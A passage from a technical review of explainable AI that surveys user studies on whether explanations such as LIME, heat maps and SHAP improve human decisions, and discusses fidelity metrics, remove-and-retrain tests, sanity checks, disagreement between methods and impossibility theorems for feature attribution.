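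The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In half the tests, people studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs again. In the other half, they saw an input and its output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

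Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which similar inputs very likely get the same output. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the output. The prototype method points to a similar known case. The composite method combines these three with LIME. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

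| Method | Income records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Only LIME on income records shows a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method improved people's predictions about altered inputs by 9.5 points (interval 1.0 to 18.1). But its explanations come from a network built to classify by similarity to stored cases, so this gain is not evidence for post-hoc explanations.

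The gain from LIME is also uncertain. Grouping the results in two ways gives 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one of them would appear significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The comparisons that found no clear gain are just as uncertain. On film reviews, the data are compatible with LIME lowering accuracy by about 9 points or raising it by about 11.

In one test item, the model had classified as positive a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". When these phrases were changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", the output became negative. LIME listed all three changed words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so anyone who relied on those weights would have expected the output to stay positive. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were right after people had seen explanations. LIME readers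 who answered wrongly had not necessarily misread the explanation, because its linear formula was a poor guide to this change.

### Radiologists and factory workers

The main evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in the same 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw a score from the same model, and a randomly assigned group also saw heat maps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heat maps, a gain of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3).

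The heat maps did not help radiologists find more lesions. Both groups found 90.4% of them, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary scans. Judging from the published averages, radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy images with heat maps and about 68% without them.

With heat maps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the model's correct outputs, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. These results match only the first half of the paper's explanation for the improvement, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Judging by its scores, the model was wrong about only five of the 50 images, so the fall in overruling is based on few cases. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that heat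 maps help radiologists catch a model's mistakes.

Senoner and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to check 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Heat maps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, a gain of 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0). Workers overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong outputs when they had heat maps and 86.4% when they didn't. The maps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could check there for a missing component without knowing how the model had reached its score.

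### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens when the model is systematically wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. After some cases without AI, they saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations.

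| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the model's predictions, since clinicians who saw only those gained 2.9 points. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they did not conceal the problem.

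The results of the two medical experiments fit together better than they first appear to. Suppose that heat maps mainly make people agree with a model more often. That helps when the model is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong. Senoner and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. If the model is right in a proportion p of cases, heat maps change the radiologists' overall accuracy by

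9.7p − 6.9(1 − p) percentage points,

where 9.7 is the rise in following correct outputs and 6.9 is the fall in overruling wrong ones. Their model was right about 90% of the images, which gives a gain of about 8 points in ordinary accuracy. The gain would disappear if the model were right only 42% of the time. This assumes that radiologists would keep behaving in the same way, which is unlikely if they noticed frequent mistakes. But it shows that a heat map can improve average accuracy without making anyone better at spotting errors.

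The experiments also differ in what participants could check. A radiologist who sees a highlighted spot on a lung can check whether it is a lesion, but a clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, infer that the model is using it as a sign of age, and discount the prediction. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* warned that doctors would rely on their own assumptions to explain why an area was highlighted. Doctors would have less to infer if an explanation of the triage software named asthma, but neither experiment tested such explanations.

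### Reviews and other trials

Later reviews suggest that AI often helps people, but that explanations don't often help them further. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found 87 studies comparing people working alone with people working with AI, and 76 reported positive results. Explanations and statements of uncertainty featured prominently in 53 studies, but their effects were sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

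*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) classed only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it reviewed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant, even though the map always came last, when practice might have helped. In another of the eight, 118 people saw counterfactual images, LIME explanations or a different kind of heat map. The counterfactual group did best on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

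The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from experiments on people making decisions with AI. About half involved explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) report in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. An average over varied tasks does not rule out gains in some of them, including the one Senoner and colleagues studied.

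Individual experiments outside medicine mostly agree with it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that a model's predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. The model's accuracy was the best predictor of its user's accuracy.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that explanations had improved results in earlier studies only where the model alone did better than both the person and the team. In that situation, people can improve by agreeing with the model more often, whether or not they understand it. When participants worked with a model about as accurate as they were, the team did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve its results further. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer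 whether it was right or wrong.

A trial can also hide this effect by leaving out the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better decisions with explanations, but its trial included only cases in which the advice was correct, so a person who accepted all of it would have gotten a perfect score.

### Do explanations make people rely on a model too much?

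Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study by Mor Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) also describes earlier studies as suggesting that explanations can make people rely more on a model when it is wrong.

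The best evidence that explanations can help comes from five experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran in 2023 with 731 people. Participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned participants more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

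This account fits the medical results fairly well. Heat maps helped the factory workers catch errors because checking a highlighted component takes a second or two. They did not help clinicians with the biased models, whose explanations took several steps to interpret. The account also suggests that a hospital could reduce over-reliance by giving doctors time to check, without changing the explanations. Unlike most diagnoses, though, a maze has a solution that anyone can verify by tracing the path.

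The kind of explanation matters too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment in which seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI to help assess how well stroke patients moved. Counterfactual explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong outputs by 21% compared with lists of important features. But when the AI was wrong, people did worse with either kind of explanation than they did alone. The therapists' performance fell less than the laypeople's. The experiment is too small to show which kind of explanation is better.

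These studies test whether people respond well to what an explanation reveals. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal the problem at all. They trained image models to rely on artificial signals, such as a tag or a blurred background, and applied three families of explanation methods. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know in advance which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, like the blur. Some heat maps also suggested that a model relied on such a signal when it did not.

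The chest X-ray networks may therefore have been an easy case, because the laterality markers were visible and plainly irrelevant to infection. If a model relied instead on the brightness or sharpness of the image, a doctor might see an ordinary-looking heat map over the lungs.

### The feeling of understanding

An explanation can make people more confident in a model without telling them anything. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 30 people and a program that recommended meals. One group saw real explanations, another saw "placebic" ones, which had the form of a reason but contained no information, and a third saw none. People reported similar trust with placebic and real explanations. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally convincing, but the result is a reason not to judge explanations by reported trust.

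Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, designed explanations to mislead. Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed how long each route would take. A simulated assistant then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and people chose again. One assistant made many true but useless remarks about traffic signals and topography, and another compared its route only with worse ones. Each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. Assistants that used formulas or flattery did so 15% and 18% of the time, respectively.

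Masters and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave a false recommendation without an explicit explanation, and it changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. But it listed the routes in order of speed, which made the better choice obvious, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole difference. At the end, 88% of participants wanted one of the assistants in their car, and the two most misleading were the most popular.

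Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed in 2020 that an explanation can mislead even if it closely matches the model's outputs. They built surrogates that replaced objectionable features, such as race, with correlated ones. People with legal training who saw these surrogates were more willing to trust a biased model. Rudin described this danger, that a surrogate can predict the model's outputs from the wrong features.

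Ratings of explanations do not reveal this kind of error. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The range for income records was almost the same. There may be a weak relationship, but a developer could not use the ratings to pick out the explanations that improve predictions.

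Some recent work nevertheless designs explanations around what readers find meaningful. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then used their answers to guide a language model in explaining a classifier's decisions. When 166 people compared these written explanations with highlighted words, the written explanations were rated higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions.

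Explanations in familiar terms are easier to use, and highlighted words often give little help to people judging a whole review. But ratings of how useful explanations seem measure plausibility, and don't test whether the classifier uses the cues the explanations mention.

### How much could an explanation help?

A trial that finds no benefit may mean that the explanation was bad, that people misused it, or that there was nothing left to improve. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell these apart, using decision theory. The researcher first specifies the decision, the possible states of the world, and a utility u(a, s), which is the value of taking action a when the true state is s. The next step is to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with some piece of information V:

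R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ].

R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information, works out how likely each state is, and chooses the best action. Nobody can do better with the same information, so R(V) is an upper limit for real people.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities from this. In their notation, X stands for everything known about the case, ∅ for no information about the individual case, and Aᴴ for the decision people make without an explanation.

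- **Theoretic value**, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain by using the facts of each case.
- **Human-complementary value**, R(X) − R(Aᴴ), is the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
- **Behavioural value** is the difference in results between people who see the explanation and people who do not.

In the triage example, let the value be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who knew only that 200 of 1,000 patients need hospital care would do best to send everyone home and would be right 80% of the time. Someone who knew each patient's severity would always be right. The theoretic value is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Doctors who follow the software are right 97% of the time, so the human-complementary value is 0.03. No explanation could raise their accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, and a trial with a few hundred decisions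 could easily miss a gain of that size.

But those 3 points consist entirely of severe asthmatics. If sending home a patient who needs care is ten times as bad as admitting one who doesn't, the potential benefit is ten times as large. The choice of utility therefore matters as much as the explanation, and reporting only average accuracy amounts to choosing a utility that treats both errors as equally bad.

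The method also implies that an explanation a program calculates from the input and output cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has the input, because it contains no new information. It can help real people only because they don't use all the information they have. For example, a doctor may have read that her patient has asthma but not considered it.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews and did only slightly better than if they had guessed from the overall proportion of deceptive reviews. LIME heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on showing which words mattered to the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

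In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Anyone who had done this calculation before the trial would have expected the explanations to make little difference.

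They also apply the method to the explanations themselves. In a simulated biopsy decision based on real hospital records, the facts of each case had a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the value achievable without them. LIME, SHAP and similar past cases each had much less value on their own. A doctor would still have had to get most of the benefit from the patient's record and X-ray.

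This result bears on a disagreement about what makes an explanation useful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments on tasks from lending to detecting toxic comments, and concludes that explanations rarely help people working with an AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets a person verify the model's recommendation. Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can also help by directing people to information they already have, or by suggesting that the model is unreliable. The triage software supports their objection, since the explanation "asthma counted against referral" does not prove that a patient needs hospital care but would still make a doctor look again.

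Under this method, an explanation's value depends only on the decision it is for, so random highlights would count as useful if they improved that decision. To measure the value of understanding the model, a researcher would have to choose a decision that depends on that understanding, such as whether to withdraw the triage software. Guo and colleagues give such an example, where the task is to tell whether a language model's training included toxic comments, using explanations that list features found inside the model. Three features contained nearly all the available information, but listing three raised accuracy by only 2 points, and listing five raised it by 4. A second language model stood in for human judges, so these figures do not show how well people would do.

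### Has anyone measured both fidelity and understanding?

If an explanation improves people's predictions, it matters whether it did so by describing the model correctly. To find out, researchers would have to measure the explanation's fidelity or faithfulness and then test what its readers can predict. The main medical trials did not do this. Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists about lesions, and Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians about diagnoses, but neither tested whether participants could predict the model. Senoner and colleagues did check that two other algorithms produced similar heat maps, but similar heat maps can all be wrong.

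Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people high-fidelity surrogates but measured only their trust. The closest attempt to relate fidelity to people's ability to predict a model is Dong Nguyen's 2018 experiment on text classifiers. Nguyen scored explanations automatically, by deleting the words they marked as important and seeing how the output changed, and also asked people to predict the output from the explanation. The two measures were moderately correlated.

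That is some evidence that more faithful explanations are more useful for prediction. But Hase and Bansal point out that Nguyen's participants predicted the model's outputs on the same texts the explanations described, so an explanation could give the answer away. Hase and Bansal's own test avoided this problem but did not score the explanations for fidelity. These experiments therefore do not show how closely an explanation must match a model before its readers can predict what the model will do with a new patient.

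## How is fidelity measured, and what have the tests found?

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 metrics for scoring explanations. Most tests of fidelity or faithfulness use one of five methods: comparing outputs, deleting features, retraining the model, randomising it, or using a model for which the right explanation is already known.

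### Comparing outputs

The simplest test is to run the model and the explanation on the same inputs and count how often they agree:

fidelity over D = (number of inputs x in D for which g(x) = h(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in D).

Here h is the black-box model, g is the explanation and D is the set of test inputs. The table applies this to two explanations of the triage software, the rule "refer if severe" and the useless rule "never refer".

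| Patients in D | Number | Fidelity of "refer if severe" | Fidelity of "never refer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 97% | 83% |
| Severe | 200 | 85% | 15% |
| Severe with asthma | 30 | 0% | 100% |

A score of 97% looks less impressive when a rule that gives everyone the same answer scores 83%. The severity rule's score also falls as the test includes a larger share of the patients whom the software treats wrongly. But testing only those patients would be a mistake, because the software gives all 30 the same decision. "Never refer" would then get a perfect score without showing how asthma affects the decision.

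Testers can also give more weight to inputs close to a particular patient, as LIME does when it fits a surrogate. Suppose again that a combination's weight halves for each fact that differs from the patient's. The severity rule then has a weighted fidelity of 56% around a severe patient with asthma. It is wrong about this patient but right about the three neighbouring combinations, so even a locally weighted average can miss an error about the patient it is centred on.

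Some explanations give each feature a number instead of predicting a decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a test for these called infidelity. The tester changes the input by various amounts I and compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average over I of ( φᵀI − [h(x) − h(x − I)] )².

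The attribution φ is the list of numbers, φᵀI is the predicted change, and a score of 0 is perfect. With its cut-off, the linear fit to the triage software matches every decision, so its fidelity is 100%. For a severe patient with asthma, however, its coefficients predict that removing the asthma will raise the output by 0.5, when it rises by 1. They also predict that making the signs mild will lower the output by 0.5, when it stays at 0. If both facts change at once, the two predictions cancel out, correctly giving no change. The average squared error over the three changes is 0.17, so infidelity detects a distortion that output agreement misses. But the score would be 0 if a tester only changed both facts together.

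Another check adds up the numbers in an attribution and compares the sum with the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to make the numbers add up pass this check trivially. SHAP is one of these methods, so passing is no evidence that it has divided the credit correctly.

Good agreement shows that an explanation predicts the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test. It would not reveal that a surrogate used the inhaler in a patient's record where the model used asthma.

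### Deleting or keeping the named features

To find out which features matter, testers can change the input. If an explanation names the features that produced an output, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. Shanklin and colleagues give the formulas for two common scores:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

R is the set of features the explanation names, and s is the model's score for the output it originally gave. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

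Suppose the triage software sends home a patient who has asthma and severe signs. Let s be 1 if the software still makes that decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let "deleting" a fact mean setting it to 0, so that the signs become mild or the asthma disappears. An explanation that names asthma gets the best possible scores. Its comprehensiveness is 1 because the software would refer the patient if the asthma were deleted, and its sufficiency is 0 because the software would still send home a patient with asthma and mild signs. An explanation that names severity gets the worst possible score on both measures.

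The two scores conflict for a patient with asthma and mild signs. Asthma alone is enough to keep this patient at home, so naming it gives perfect sufficiency. But its comprehensiveness is the worst possible, because the mild signs would keep the patient at home even if asthma were deleted. Both scores are correct, and a doctor who wants to know whether the decision would have been different without asthma needs comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that testers have to justify their choice of score by stating what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results.

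A more basic problem with deletion is that most models cannot run with a feature missing. The tester has to substitute a value, and the result can depend on which one. Suppose the software refers a severely ill patient without asthma, and the explanation names only severity. The explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score if the tester fills the asthma entry with "no", but the worst score if the tester fills it with "yes".

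With images, the replacement can also produce something unlike anything the model has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar. An explanation could therefore do well on a deletion test because the replacement pixels confused the model, even if the deleted pixels had contained nothing important.

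In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by a deletion test on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed greatly depending on whether they replaced the deleted pixels with, for example, random noise, a single colour or a local average. They showed that this happens even with a linear model, in which each pixel adds its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, to the score. Setting a pixel to zero removes wᵢxᵢ, which favours methods that multiply weight by value. Adding random noise changes the score by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, which favours methods that report only the weight.

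The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. It produced much steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images very unlike the network's training data. The steadiness may therefore reflect how quickly a method produces images that resemble that data.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Picard and colleagues generate a replacement image for each model, designed so that the last layer before the output detects nothing. These images removed information with less distortion than the usual replacements. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of changes that developers trained the model to handle. This avoids strange inputs, but it doesn't help a hospital that has bought a finished model.

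Patient records are easier to alter realistically than photographs. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" usually produces a record of a patient who could exist, although testers may have to change related entries too.

### Retraining without the named features

Hooker and colleagues' own repair is to retrain the model after the deletion, a test they call ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

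1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10% up to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, so that the blank areas are no longer strange to them.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion. The better the explanation method, the more accuracy should fall.

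Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Three basic methods did no better than random deletion, and often did worse. These were the plain gradient, which underlies the simplest saliency maps; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The three methods also did no better than a filter that finds edges in a picture without using the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did not help either. But two close relatives, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random deletion.

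The basic methods had looked successful in the ordinary deletion test, so retraining matters. But it also changes what the test measures, because the retrained network is not the one the explanation describes. Suppose an explanation of the triage software correctly says that it relies on asthma. A tester who deletes asthma from every record and retrains may get an equally accurate model that uses the inhaler instead, and wrongly conclude that asthma was unimportant. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant features and recommend deleting different amounts of the input, since accuracy should fall sharply once every copy of the information has gone.

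*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another weakness in both ROAR and a later test called ROAD, a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. ROAR can help researchers choose between methods, but its results are averages over thousands of images and retrained networks, so a doctor cannot use them to determine whether a particular explanation is right.

### Randomising the model

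An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

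Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Randomizing the network's weights hardly changed their maps, which looked much like the output of an edge detector.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. But the pixels' signs had changed, so the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. Anyone who judged the maps by eye, or ignored the signs, would have thought that randomising the layers had little effect on the explanation.

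According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), whether a method fails these tests depends on the images. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for a trained network differed visibly from those for one with random weights. One possible reason for the original failure is that a picture with a single object leaves little else to highlight, whatever the weights are.

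Passing shows only that an explanation method responds to the model. For example, a program that fits the best one-feature rule to the triage software would produce "refer if severe", and would usually produce a different rule if the software decided at random. The program would pass even though its rule omits asthma. Failing is more informative, because a map that stays the same when the network's weights are random cannot show what the network has learned.

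### Models with a known answer

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary black-box model. Oh and Jin point out that comparing a heat map with a doctor's outline of the diseased area tests the explanation only if the model already relies on the right features. A correct heat map for the chest X-ray networks would have highlighted the laterality markers and so failed the comparison.

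Researchers therefore build cases where they know the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses networks whose connections were set by hand. This is the safest approach, since a network trained on artificial data may not have learned the rule that generated the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses trained networks that identify geometric shapes on cluttered backgrounds. These networks were correct about 99% of the time on new backgrounds, so it is reasonable to assume they relied on the shapes.

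Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took a third approach and measured each part's importance by removing it and recording how the model's output changed. Their artificial data let them remove a bird's wing, for example, without leaving a strange gap in the picture. They compared these measurements with the results of nine explanation methods. The table gives average similarity scores for six of them, where 1 is a perfect match.

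| Method | Black-and-white images | Time series | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

KernelSHAP is a general-purpose way to estimate SHAP values, RISE hides random parts of the input, and LORE derives rules from examples near the input. None of the methods did well on every kind of data. The plain gradient's near-perfect score on the tables is less impressive because they had only three features and the model had learned a smooth formula. On images, a second measure almost reversed the ranking of the methods. LIME scored 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, the same as a random map would. LIME used patches that separated the bird from the background, so it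 found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

A method can also score low in this benchmark because it measures something different. For a mild patient with asthma, removing either fact alone leaves the triage software's decision unchanged, so both have a measured importance of 0. SHAP gives each fact −0.125, its share of the difference from the average output. SHAP would therefore score lower here even though its values are correct by its own definition. Even so, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure what happens when a fact changes, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

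*Rule of Thumb* (2026) criticises another benchmark, OpenXAI, for treating the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation for every person. This rewards methods that give everyone the same explanation. The coefficients correctly show how the model's underlying score responds to a change in each feature, but they are the wrong explanation of what made one person's score unusually high or low.

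Results also vary between datasets of the same kind. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. On Californian house prices, both methods failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. On a stricter score based on the ranking of features, where random attributions get about 0, SHAP scored 0.63 for houses and 0.29 for wine, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. A developer who tested a method on only one dataset could easily overestimate how faithful it would be on another.

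A good score on such metrics also does not guarantee better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared common metrics for Shapley-value explanations with the results of 3,735 human-AI interactions and reports that the metrics did not correspond to how well people decided. The explanations consistently made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

### How often do explanation methods disagree?

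Many developers use several explanation methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said that they almost always did this and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared mainly about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the k most important features in explanations A and B:

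feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) ÷ k.

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. The methods disagreed severely on a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was only 0.001.

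The methods seemed to agree better on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, partly because the data had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five had to share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 60%, and random lists would average 71%. Measures that took account of order showed more disagreement. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.

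Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with explanation methods and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree even when both are correct. For example, for a severely ill patient with asthma, SHAP gives severity a share of +0.125, while changing severity alone has no effect on the triage software's output. A doctor who saw both results without knowing what each one meant could not use either.

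Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This training might make the model simpler and easier to explain, but someone would have to check whether it does. Sullivan points out that people can also make explanations look acceptable when the model is not.

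### When attributions do no better than guessing

The most serious result about attribution methods is a mathematical proof. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered methods with two properties that many people regard as strengths:

- A method is **complete** if the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
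- A method is **linear** if, whenever the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get in a model of its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof concerns a person who sees a feature's contribution and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature changed a little. A medical example shows how it works:

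1. Suppose that a model gives a patient with a temperature of 38 °C a risk score of 0.6, that the average score is 0.4, and that temperature is the only feature.
2. Any complete method must then give temperature a contribution of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.
3. Now imagine two models that both give 0.6 at 38 °C. Near that temperature, the score rises with temperature in the first model and falls in the second.
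4. The scores at temperatures far from 38 °C can take whatever values bring each model's average to 0.4. Temperature then has a contribution of +0.2 in both models.
5. The same construction works when there are many features, because a sufficiently flexible type of model includes models in which the other features have no effect. Linearity then requires temperature to get the same contribution as before.
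6. A doctor who sees only "+0.2" therefore cannot tell whether a slightly higher temperature would raise the score or lower it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any two ways in which the output might respond near the patient, and for any value of the contribution. They express the result in terms of two success rates. Specificity is how often the doctor correctly recognises the first kind of response, and sensitivity is how often she correctly recognises the second, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. If she has only the attribution to go on, then

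specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

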